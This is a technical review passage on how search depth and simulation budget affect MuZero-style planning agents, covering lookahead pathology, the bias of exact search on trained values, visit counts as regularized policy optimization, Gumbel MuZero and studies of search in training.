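The h-step greedy policy jumps straight to the best move found, which can make learning unstable when the values are noisy. Protopapas and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, studied a gentler update. In one version, the new probability of each move is proportional to

π(a|s) · exp(η Qₕ(s, a))

where π is the current policy, η is a step size and Qₕ is the move's value after an h-step lookahead. With suitable step sizes, the distance from optimal play again shrinks by a factor of γʰ per update.

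If the estimates of Qₕ are wrong by up to b, a shortfall of up to 2b / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ)) can remain however long training runs. At γ = 0.99, this is 20,000b for one step of lookahead and about 2,090b for ten, assuming b is the same at both depths. Protopapas and Barakat sample from the true environment, so they can keep b small by drawing more samples, though the number needed grows exponentially with h. An agent with a learned model can't keep b small this way, because running more simulations doesn't correct the model's errors.

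On DeepSea, a grid-world test with 64 × 64 cells, searching deeper reduced the number of updates needed and usually the total computing time. At depth h = 100, one update was enough because the search had in effect solved the whole problem. In a harder test, intermediate depths did best. Protopapas and Barakat consider AlphaZero related to their algorithm but know of no proof that AlphaZero converges.

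### Lookahead pathology

Long before MuZero, research on game trees found that deeper search can lead to worse decisions, an effect now called lookahead pathology. Minimax search assumes that each player picks the move that is best for them, and passes the values of the leaves up the tree accordingly. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal tried to explain why this gives better values than evaluating the current position directly. In their models it gave worse ones, because minimax amplified the errors in the evaluation, as *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts. Judea Pearl also analysed the effect.

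Suppose an evaluation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about each position. If a player has five moves and all of them lose, the search wrongly rates the player's position as won when the evaluation is wrong about any of the five, which happens 41% of the time. If exactly one of the five moves wins, the search misses the win only when the evaluation is wrong about that move and right about the other four, which happens 6.6% of the time. A level of search can therefore raise or lower the error rate, depending on which kind of position is more common.

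The early models assumed that the values of the leaves are independent of each other, which isn't true in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied which factors matter most. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), it found that pathology is worst when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated true values, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. Nau and colleagues found examples in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so the effect doesn't require two players. *Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko) examined the effect on a larger scale in pathfinding.

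Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS has the same problem. They tested UCT, a standard version without a learned prior, on artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, the winning player always has only one move that keeps the win. About 40–50% of chess positions sampled at two stages of the game had a critical rate above 0.9, based on evaluations by the engine Stockfish.

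They proved that at a critical rate of 1, UCT can get worse with more simulations even when its evaluation of every node is perfect. This happens because UCT averages the evaluations below each move. The shares of won positions below the right move and a wrong one start out completely different, but with b moves per position, the difference shrinks by a factor of b with each level. With two moves per position, it is only about 3 percentage points five levels further down. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to these deep positions, and the averages for the two moves become almost equal. Hamrick and colleagues saw a related failure when they made MuZero search breadth-first.

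The proof requires a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a budget of 100 simulations, but in experiments the effect appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and ran up to 100,000 simulations per decision. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. MuZero's prior should give some protection because it concentrates visits on a few moves, but a prior that favours the wrong move would concentrate visits on that move.

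### Errors in the model and the best horizon

So far the search has used the true rules. When an agent instead estimates its model from data, a shorter horizon can give better play even with unlimited computing time. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this as overfitting. Their agent plans with a discount γ lower than the problem's own discount γₑ, which shortens its horizon to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

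With γ = 0, the agent compares only immediate rewards. If it knows the rewards and no two moves tie, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about later positions. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some model, until the set includes almost every policy. With little data, a planner choosing from so many may pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

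If the agent has seen n samples of every move in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with optimal play is at most

(γₑ − γ)Rₘₐₓ / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² · √[(1/2n) · log(2|S||A||Π| / δ)]

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward, |S| and |A| count the states and moves, and |Π| counts the policies that could be optimal at this γ. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it vanishes when γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of trusting a wrong model. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its leading factor by 100, and |Π| can only grow as well. More data shrinks the second term, so the best horizon gets longer.

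Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two moves each. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below the true discount of 0.99. They then ran UCT on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, with an accurate simulator but limited simulations. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward at each of three budgets (5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations), and this depth was greater for the larger budgets. Having too few simulations can therefore limit the useful search depth, much as an inaccurate model can, even when the simulator is accurate.

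MuZero differs from these planners in one important way. A shallow search still counts distant rewards, because the value estimates at its leaves include them. What it trades off is errors in the values against errors in the model. If each predicted reward is wrong by at most eᵣ and each leaf value by at most eᵥ, the predicted return of an h-move line is wrong by at most

eᵣ(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ) + γʰeᵥ

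Greater depth lowers this only if eᵣ is less than (1 − γ)eᵥ. At γ = 0.997, the error in each reward must be under 0.3% of the error in the values. The formula also understates the error of deep searches, because it keeps eᵥ constant, while a learned model's imagined positions usually become less accurate with each step.

Tests with learned models outside board games show the same compromise. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent for continuous control that plans six steps ahead by default. When only the trained agent's planning horizon was varied, the best results on all four tasks came at horizons between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

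No single horizon suits every position. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans less far ahead where the error is large. The agent learned more efficiently than the baselines. Even with an accurate model, the loss from using a short horizon depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

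### When an exact search makes a trained agent worse

Model error can't explain every failure of deeper search. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) eliminated model error by searching with the Atari emulator itself. They used trained Rainbow agents, which learn a value Q̂(s, a) for each move and normally play the highest-valued move without searching. They added an exhaustive search to depth d that summed the exact rewards along every sequence of moves, used Q̂ at the leaves, and played the first move of the best sequence. This is the h-step greedy policy with a perfect model.

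Scores often fell, in some games to the level of random play. The drop was largest at depth one.

One frame from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, shows what went wrong. The ball is falling and the paddle should go left. Rainbow's values for the current position correctly favour left. But when the search looks one exact step ahead, the position after moving left has the lowest values, so the search chooses right. Those low values are accurate, since the agent is about to lose the ball. The values after the other moves are too high, because the trained agent rarely makes those moves and has had little chance to learn what follows them.

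Over 200 episodes, Hallak and colleagues measured the Bellman error, the difference between a move's value and the value computed one step later. The error was 1.5 times lower for the moves Rainbow preferred than for other moves in Breakout, and 2 times lower in Frostbite. Rainbow and its own one-step search chose the same move in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Picking at random would have matched Rainbow's choice about 25% of the time in Breakout, which has 4 moves, and 5.6% in Frostbite, which has 18, so the search chose the moves with lower error less often than chance.

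#### The correction term

Hallak and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the errors. Let A be the number of moves. They assume that the leaf values are correct on average but noisy, with standard deviation σₒ for leaves under the agent's preferred move and a larger σₑ for leaves under the other moves. They also assume that the leaves within each group are otherwise identical.

The largest of n noisy values tends to be too high, by about σ√(2 log n) for normally distributed noise. At depth d there are Aᵈ⁻¹ leaves below the agent's own move and nearly Aᵈ below the others. The other moves therefore get a larger upward push, for two reasons: their values are noisier, and there are more of them. With a small adjustment for accuracy, the difference is

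√(2 log A) · (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

The formula also suggests why depth one performs so poorly. At that depth, the agent's own move has a single leaf, so its estimated value gets no upward bias, while the maximum over the other A − 1 moves' noisy values is still biased upward.

To use the correction, the search has to estimate the noise. It treats the value of a move before and after one step of search as two samples of the same quantity. If they differ by the Bellman error δ, their sample variance is δ²/2, so δ/√2 can stand in for σ. This gives

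B = √(log A) · (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d − 1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8

where δₒ is the error for the agent's own move and δₑ is the average for the others. The corrected search subtracts γᵈB from the value of every move except the agent's own. Under the assumptions, and with the exact noise levels, the agent's own move then has the higher expected score exactly when it really is the better choice.

The measured error ratios explain why performance suffered most in Frostbite. At depth two, B is about 2.8 times δₒ in Frostbite and 1.1 times δₒ in Breakout.

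With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth. At depth one the corrected search already beat plain Rainbow, and at depth four it often more than doubled Rainbow's score, with roughly a fivefold gain in BeamRider. Asteroids was an exception, because the uncorrected search did just as well there. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a constant that they tuned, so the formula alone doesn't explain all of the gain. They note that the discount γᵈ eventually makes the correction fade as the tree gets deeper. At a discount of 0.99, that would begin only around depth fifty, far deeper than any tree they tested.

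#### Training with the search switched on

The mismatch arises because Rainbow learned its values without search. In a second experiment, Hallak and colleagues trained agents from scratch, using uncorrected search to choose every move. They used DQN, the simpler algorithm that Rainbow builds on, and stopped each run after two days on the same hardware. The first two columns give published scores for DQN and Rainbow without search after a similar amount of training. The other four give scores for DQN with search.

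| Game | Rainbow, no search | DQN, no search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 327 | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Space Invaders | 2,162 | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,600 | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Asteroids | 1,594 | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Video Pinball | 641,235 | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

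Searching to depth four beat searching to depth one in every game, and beat Rainbow in four of the five. The improvement was less regular than Hallak and colleagues describe, since scores dipped at depth three in Breakout and at depth four in Video Pinball. The searching agents had access to the exact emulator, which DQN and Rainbow did not.

MuZero is closer to these agents than to Rainbow with a search added afterwards, because it learns the values of the positions its search selects. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single inflated estimate, and the prior limits visits to unfamiliar moves. This protection weakens if the agent searches much more widely or deeply in play than in training, because it then reaches positions that were rare in the training games.

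## Mathematical results on how search changes the prior

Deeper search changes the values a MuZero agent computes, but the agent chooses actions by visit counts, which also depend on the prior. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that these counts approximate the policy with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the prior.

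### Visit counts as a compromise

Take one position with A legal moves. Let p(a) be the prior probability of move a, q(a) the value the search has found for it, n(a) its visits and N the total number of visits. To avoid dividing by zero, Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move, so the share of visits is

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N)

The pUCT rule, without its small logarithm, then picks the move with the highest

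q(a) + λ · p(a)/π̂(a), where λ = c√N / (A + N)

The bonus is largest for moves whose share of the visits is furthest below their share of the prior. Now consider a separate problem, which involves no tree. Among all policies y, find the one that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y), where KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a))

The first sum is the expected value of playing y, and the second part is the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when y equals the prior and infinite when y rules out a move that the prior allows.

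At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't help. The slope q(a) + λp(a)/y(a) must therefore be the same for every move. Call it α. Rearranging gives the solution

π̄(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities sum to one. It always lies between the largest q(a) + λp(a) and the largest q(a) plus λ, so a program can find it quickly by bisection.

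The slope has the same form as the pUCT score. Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* that π̄ is essentially the policy that makes all the scores equal. The search keeps pushing the visit shares towards π̄, because each simulation visits the move with the highest score and a visit shrinks that move's bonus. Grill and colleagues proved that the next move visited always has a share of visits no higher than its probability under π̄. If π̄ stayed fixed during the search, no move's share of visits would end up more than (A − 1)/(A + N) away from its probability under π̄.

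The multiplier λ falls roughly as 1/√N once the number of simulations, N, exceeds the number of legal moves. With fewer simulations, the extra visit counted for each move makes λ depart from this pattern. Frankston and Howard leave out the extra visit and use c/√N, which falls from the first simulation.

### The same two moves at three budgets

The moves L and R again have priors of 0.8 and 0.2, with c = 1.25. If their value estimates stay fixed at 0 for L and 0.5 for R, then with four simulations λ = 1.25 × 2/6 = 0.417, and α = 0.667 solves the equation. L gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.417/0.667 = 0.5, and R gets the other half.

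| Simulations | λ | π̄ for L | π̄ for R | Visits from pUCT, L–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2–2 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 12–38 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 55–745 |

The last column comes from running pUCT with these fixed values, and it follows π̄ closely at every budget.

Acting on the prior and acting on a long search are therefore two ends of one scale. When λ is very large, π̄ nearly equals the prior. As λ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the move with the highest value. The search budget sets λ, which determines how far a given difference in value can move π̄ from the prior. If all the moves have the same value, π̄ equals the prior at any budget.

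The depth limit doesn't appear in λ and affects the result only through the values. In the earlier example, a search with D = 1 gave L a value of 0.4 and R a value of 0.3, although L was a dead end. With 800 simulations and those values, π̄ gives L a probability of 0.94, up from 0.8 in the prior. The larger budget makes the agent rely more on its one-move-ahead values without making them more accurate.

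### When a short search makes the policy worse

Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts follow π̄ poorly when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves. First, counts are whole numbers, so a search with five simulations can only assign probabilities in fifths. Second, when the search finds a good value late, π̄ changes at once, but the counts need many more visits to reflect it. Third, some moves never get a visit, so the search has no information to improve their priors.

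A short search can produce a policy worse than the prior. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from the prior earns 0.2 on average, while one that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one always earns 0.

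Ordinary pUCT does the same here with two simulations. If the first simulation goes to the move with the highest prior, the second goes to the next most probable move, because one visit has halved the first move's bonus. The training target is then 0.5 for each of these moves and 0 for the best move, so training on it would push the best move's prior towards zero. pUCT would not try that move until its fourth simulation.

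During training, AlphaZero and MuZero add random noise to the prior at the root so that the search sometimes visits unlikely moves. Danihelka and colleagues note that the noise doesn't guarantee an improved policy, since it can make a good prior worse.

Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with π̄ for acting, for training and for choosing paths inside the tree. They tested this in a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which offers at most 18 possible moves at each step. With 5 simulations per move, the modified agent learned faster and scored much higher than the original, and most of the gain came from using π̄ as the training target. The two agents performed comparably with about 24 simulations or more. At 50, the small remaining gain came mostly from using π̄ inside the tree, where many nodes still have few visits.

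### Gumbel MuZero

Using π̄ doesn't solve the three-move example, because the search still has to visit the right move. Danihelka and colleagues designed Gumbel MuZero so that, if the values are correct, the move chosen after any number of simulations is on average at least as good as a move sampled from the prior.

The method draws a random number g(a) for every move from the Gumbel distribution, for example by computing −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. The move with the highest g(a) + log p(a) is then an exact random sample from the prior. The n moves with the highest totals are a sample of n different moves, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. Gumbel MuZero searches only these n moves, and afterwards plays the one with the highest

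g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function.

Without σ(q(a)), the agent would play the move with the highest g(a) + log p(a), which is equivalent to sampling from the prior. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice to another move in the sample, but only if that move has a higher value, because its g(a) + log p(a) is lower. The new choice is therefore at least as good as the old one for every draw of the random numbers, and so also on average. The proof depends on using the same numbers g(a) both to pick the sample and to make the final choice.

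In the three-move example, a sample of two moves includes the best one with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.486. If σ is steep enough for the agent to play that move whenever it is in the sample, the agent earns 0.486 on average. It earns 0.2 on average if it acts on the prior alone, and nothing if it searches only the two most probable moves.

#### Dividing the simulations

In a real search, one visit gives only a rough estimate of a move's value, so the agent has to decide how often to visit each sampled move. The pUCT rule comes from a method for problems in which every trial counts toward the result. At the root of a search tree, only the final choice counts, so visiting a bad move only wastes time.

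Gumbel MuZero uses sequential halving, which splits the simulations equally among rounds and drops the weaker half of the moves after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, each of the four rounds gets about 50 simulations. The 16 moves get three visits each, the best eight get six more, the best four get twelve more, and the last two get 25 more.

The function σ multiplies q(a), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move. More search gives the values more weight against the prior, as in ordinary MuZero, but in Gumbel MuZero they have a lot of weight from the start. After a single visit, a lead of 0.1 in value already multiplies a move's odds by about 160. A small budget limits how many moves Gumbel MuZero can compare much more than it limits how far the agent can depart from the prior. On Atari, Danihelka and colleagues cut the multiplier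 to a tenth of that value. Making it too large hurt scores in Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters and the prior holds useful information.

#### A training target for every move

The network also needs a target for moves the search didn't visit. Gumbel MuZero fills each gap with the prior's average value, v = Σ p(a)q(a), estimated from the value network and the values found so far. It then trains the prior towards

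π′(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(σ(completed q(a)))

A visited move gains probability relative to the unvisited moves if its value is above v and loses if it is below. Unvisited moves keep their probabilities relative to one another. Danihelka and colleagues proved that this target is also at least as good as the prior when the values are correct. In the three-move example with two simulations, suppose the search visits the two worthless moves and the estimate of v is exact, at 0.2. Both visited moves then lose so much probability that nearly all of it goes to the third move, which the search never visited.

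This target solves the earlier problem with the two policies in the penalty swapped, so that KL(y, p) replaces KL(p, y). The swap reduces the probability of weak moves much more sharply. With the values 0 and 0.5 and λ = 0.044, L would have a probability of about 0.00005, compared with 0.07 under the original penalty.

#### Results with 2 to 16 simulations

In 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably even with 2. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. Sequential halving can't explain this success, because the Ms. Pac-Man agents with 18 or fewer simulations didn't use it. In 19×19 Go and chess with 400 simulations, the Gumbel agents did at least as well as the original agents.

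Training also takes less computation with fewer simulations. Based on measurements in 9×9 Go, going from 200 simulations to 4 could make each training step about 24 times faster.

All the Go agents used 800 simulations per move when tested, regardless of how many they used in training. The results therefore show that an agent can learn with two simulations per move, but not that it can play well with two. The MiniZero comparison showed that training with two simulations is less effective than training with many.

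The guarantee also depends on correct values, which can't be guaranteed with a learned model. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which repeats a Gumbel search several times at the same state to control simulated robots, restates this condition. Each round keeps the best action found so far, so that action's estimated value can't fall if the estimates stay fixed, but the agent's real performance can still get worse. A Gumbel search can also favour a move whose value the network overestimates, as the exact search of Hallak and colleagues did.

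### Recursive search with the same formula

Computing π̄ at a node requires only the priors, the values of the moves and the number of simulations. Frankston and Howard use this to build RMCTS, a search that doesn't need to select moves one visit at a time. Each node uses one simulation for its own network evaluation and divides the rest among its moves in proportion to the prior. This fixes the shape of the tree before any value comes back. The program evaluates all nodes at the same depth in one batch, then works from the leaves to the root, computing π̄ at each node and passing the expected value under π̄ to the node's parent.

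A small one-player game shows why the recursion matters. Going left ends the game with a score of 1, and going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. The prior is uniform at both choices. Averaging the outcomes on the right would value that branch at −0.5, so the agent would go left. With 1,003 simulations, RMCTS first computes π̄ for the second choice, which gives the better move a probability of 0.996. The right branch is then worth about 1.98, and the agent goes right with probability 0.984.

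Ordinary MCTS needs one round of network evaluation per simulation, while RMCTS needs one per level of the tree. On one Othello position with 2,048 simulations, RMCTS cut the search time from 790 to 14 milliseconds. When the programs searched 64 positions at once, as they would in training, ordinary MCTS could also batch its evaluations, but RMCTS was still 1.5 to 18 times faster, depending on the game and the budget.

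The drawback of RMCTS is that it can't redirect simulations towards a promising move. In 64 games of Othello with the same network and 256 simulations for each side, it lost by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations against its opponent's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took only 0.18 seconds per game, compared with its opponent's 2.3. Frankston and Howard report that, across Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

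The prior also determines how deep RMCTS searches. If the highest-prior move at every node has a probability of 0.5, 800 simulations reach about 8 moves deep along the line of those moves. With a probability of 0.8, they reach about 22. RMCTS doesn't adjust this depth to its results, so it searches deeply after a bad move with a high prior and only shallowly after a good move with a low one. All the tests used the real rules of the games. Frankston and Howard say the method also applies to MuZero, but a learned model would add its own errors along the longer lines.

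*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search without fixing the tree in advance. pUCT is deterministic, so parallel copies would all follow the same path. The paper's method instead samples many paths at once from a policy like π′, merges those that end at the same leaf, and updates the tree before sampling again.

### Trusting each value according to its accuracy

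Gumbel MuZero's σ applies the same multiplier to all the values at a node, regardless of how many visits each value is based on. In the example with 200 simulations, the last two moves remaining end with about 46 visits each, while the first eight eliminated have three each. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) addresses a similar weakness in pUCT by reversing the derivation of Grill and colleagues to get selection rules that account for how much each move's results vary. These rules beat pUCT on several benchmarks without extra computation.

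Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give each move its own step size. Their new policy is

π′(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(Â(a)/η(a)), with η(a) = β(1 + σ²(a)/τ²)

Here Â(a) is the estimated advantage of move a, which is its value minus the average value under the prior. σ²(a) is the variance of the error in that estimate (not the function σ used by Gumbel MuZero), and β and τ² are constants to tune. If the variance equals τ², the advantage has half the effect it would have if the estimate were exact. Uncertain moves therefore stay closer to their prior probabilities, whether they look good or bad. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would instead always lower their scores.

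Oren and colleagues proved that this policy is the best solution to a decision problem in which errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. In a tree search, they estimate the variance of each action's value as proportional to 1/n(a), where n(a) is the number of visits to action a. This can understate the uncertainty, because further visits don't remove an error that the network repeats throughout a branch.

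With the new rule, Gumbel AlphaZero finished an average of 107.8 Elo points above the original over five training runs on 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move. This corresponds to scoring about 65% against the original. The lead grew to 277 points, or about 83%, when the network also predicted a separate value for every move, which the search can use for unvisited moves in place of a single average. Adding these predictions made the original Gumbel AlphaZero weaker, which fits the idea that it relies too heavily on rough estimates.

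These agents had learned from different searches, so their networks differed too. To isolate the search, Oren and colleagues ran one set of trained networks with pUCT, the Gumbel search and the new rule, each with and without the per-move values. They compared the six versions in 9×9 Go and chess at budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations. The new rule with per-move values was the strongest at every budget in both games, and pUCT was nearly always the weakest. The way a search combines the prior with the values therefore affects playing strength even when the network and the budget stay the same.

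Without the per-move values, the new rule matched or beat the Gumbel search at most budgets, but it did worse at two small ones, 8 and 24 simulations. Oren and colleagues had tuned its constants at 64 simulations in Go and used them everywhere, so different settings might close that gap.

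## A controlled study of search depth, budget and use

The mathematical results don't show how much search contributes to a real MuZero agent, or whether it contributes during training or during play. Hamrick and colleagues tested this most directly. They switched search on or off separately for producing training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. They also varied the search depth and budget. Most of the benefit came from using search during training, and in most tasks a search two moves deep trained the policy prior about as well as a deeper one.

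### Eight tasks and five agents

Two of the eight tasks are the Atari games Ms. Pacman, a chase through a maze, and Hero, a mine rescue with rare rewards. Minipacman is a toy version of Ms. Pacman that generates a new maze for each game. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The fifth task is 9×9 Go. The other three are simulated control tasks: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand up. Each control signal is continuous, so Hamrick and colleagues divided its range into five settings.

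The search budget was 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 elsewhere. With these budgets, full MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels and won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level.

Hamrick and colleagues trained each agent ten times per task from different random seeds, and took the median score over the last tenth of training. To compare tasks, they put the scores on a common scale:

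normalised score = 100 × (agent − untrained network) / (full MuZero − untrained network)

The five agents differ in where they use search. "Search" in the table means search without a depth limit.

| Agent | Source of training targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | search with D = 1 | prior | prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | search | prior | prior | 68.5% |
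| Data | search with D = 1 | search | prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | search | search | prior | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | search | search | search | 100% |

Better training targets add 21.8 points to the One-Step score, and better moves during training add 20.0. Using both adds 43.6, close to the sum of the two, and a statistical test showed no evidence that either gain depends on the other. Targets from a deeper search give the network more information about what to do in a given position. Choosing training moves by search changes which positions the network learns from, because a stronger player reaches different ones.

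### Differences between tasks

The medians hide some complete failures.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |

In Sokoban the Data agent learned nothing useful, and in Acrobot the Learn agent did no better than an untrained network. The Acrobot failure seems to come from a poor model, because the Learn agent earned rewards there when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct its observations. Across the five tasks where they tried it, this extra training usually made agents start improving sooner but did not change the overall pattern.

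Search at test time mattered most in Acrobot and Go, where the prior alone reached only 33% and 56% of full MuZero's score, respectively. Some of this gap may be because the agents sampled moves from the prior, and randomly chosen forces can easily unbalance a pendulum. An agent that always took the most probable move might have come closer to full MuZero.

The Data agent beat full MuZero in Hero and Minipacman. The Hero result could be chance, since full MuZero's ten runs ranged from about 16,000 to 37,000 points. The Minipacman result is less likely to be chance, because the Data agent's 104.9% corresponds to about 325 points and the best of the ten full MuZero runs scored 319.

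The One-Step agent's model also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the other agents' models learned to predict five. Some of the gain over One-Step may therefore come from the longer predictions, which can teach the network better latent states even if no search uses them.

Two later experiments suggest that this effect is large. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, built an agent that learns a MuZero-like model but looks only one move ahead with it. Its Atari scores fell when they trained the model to predict one step ahead instead of five. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested agents on unseen levels of 16 video games, scoring them from 0 to 1. An agent without a model scored 0.36. Training it to predict five steps ahead, without using the predictions to plan, raised the score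 to 0.45. Full MuZero, which also searches with the model, scored 0.50, so training the model improved the score more than searching with it did.

### How deep the training search has to go

In the depth experiment, Hamrick and colleagues kept the search budget fixed and trained agents with the search depth limited to D = 1, 2, 3 or 5, or not limited. The limit applied to the searches that produced the training targets and chose the moves during training. In the test, the agents played from the prior, so the scores measure how well searching to a given depth trains the prior, not how well an agent plays when it searches to that depth.

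Depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with D = 2 reached reasonable scores, although deeper searches did better. The table gives rank correlations for this experiment and three others described below. A value of 1 means more depth or more simulations always went with a higher score, and −1 means the reverse. "Unclear" marks trends too weak to distinguish from chance.

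| Task | Depth limit in training | Budget in training | Budget in play, learned model | Budget in play, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | unclear | 0.76 | unclear | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | unclear | 0.88 | unclear | 0.48 |
| Hero | unclear | 0.75 | unclear | unclear |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.52 | 0.61 | unclear | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.88 | 0.70 | −0.39 | 0.46 |
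| Sokoban | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 9×9 Go | 0.96 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

Depth helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, and hurt in Minipacman. But a rank correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. The Minipacman agents trained without a depth limit all scored between 298 and 302, so even a small drop would show up as a strong correlation. The five-agent comparison suggests a difference of about 8%, with scores of about 325 points for one-step targets and 300 for unlimited ones.

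Searches with no depth limit also weren't very deep. A search with 10 simulations can't reach more than 10 moves ahead, and usually reaches far fewer. In Sokoban, which has five moves per position, a complete tree of depth two already contains 30 positions, more than a search can visit with 25 simulations. The experiment therefore compares shallow trees with moderately deep ones, and provides little evidence about the 800-simulation searches of the original board-game agents.

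Hallak and colleagues found a stronger effect of depth when they trained DQN agents with exhaustive search at depths one to four. In two other games, Boxing and Pong, the depth-four agent reached the highest possible score in the first training iteration. However, their agents searched with the exact emulator. They also kept searching during testing, so their scores include the benefit of search during play, which the depth experiment of Hamrick and colleagues left out.

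### Why a shallow search can train a far-sighted prior

An agent trained with D = 1 can still learn to plan for distant rewards, because each search ends in a value estimate. Suppose a game's only reward lies eight moves ahead and all value estimates are initially zero. At first, a one-step search from the starting position finds nothing. But the agent sometimes collects the reward, so the position before it soon gets a high value. A one-step search from one move further back then finds that high value, and training raises the estimate for that earlier position too. After enough rounds, the high value reaches the starting position, and a one-step search there picks the right first move.

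Eight rounds of one-step updates apply the operator T from the h-step results eight times, just as one eight-step search does. The agents in the experiment could pass values back more than one step per round, because their value targets included the real rewards of the next 10 moves in the Atari games, Minipacman and Sokoban, and of the next 30 or 50 in the control tasks. A depth limit of 1 restricts how far ahead a single search imagines, but the trained policy's choices can still take account of later consequences.

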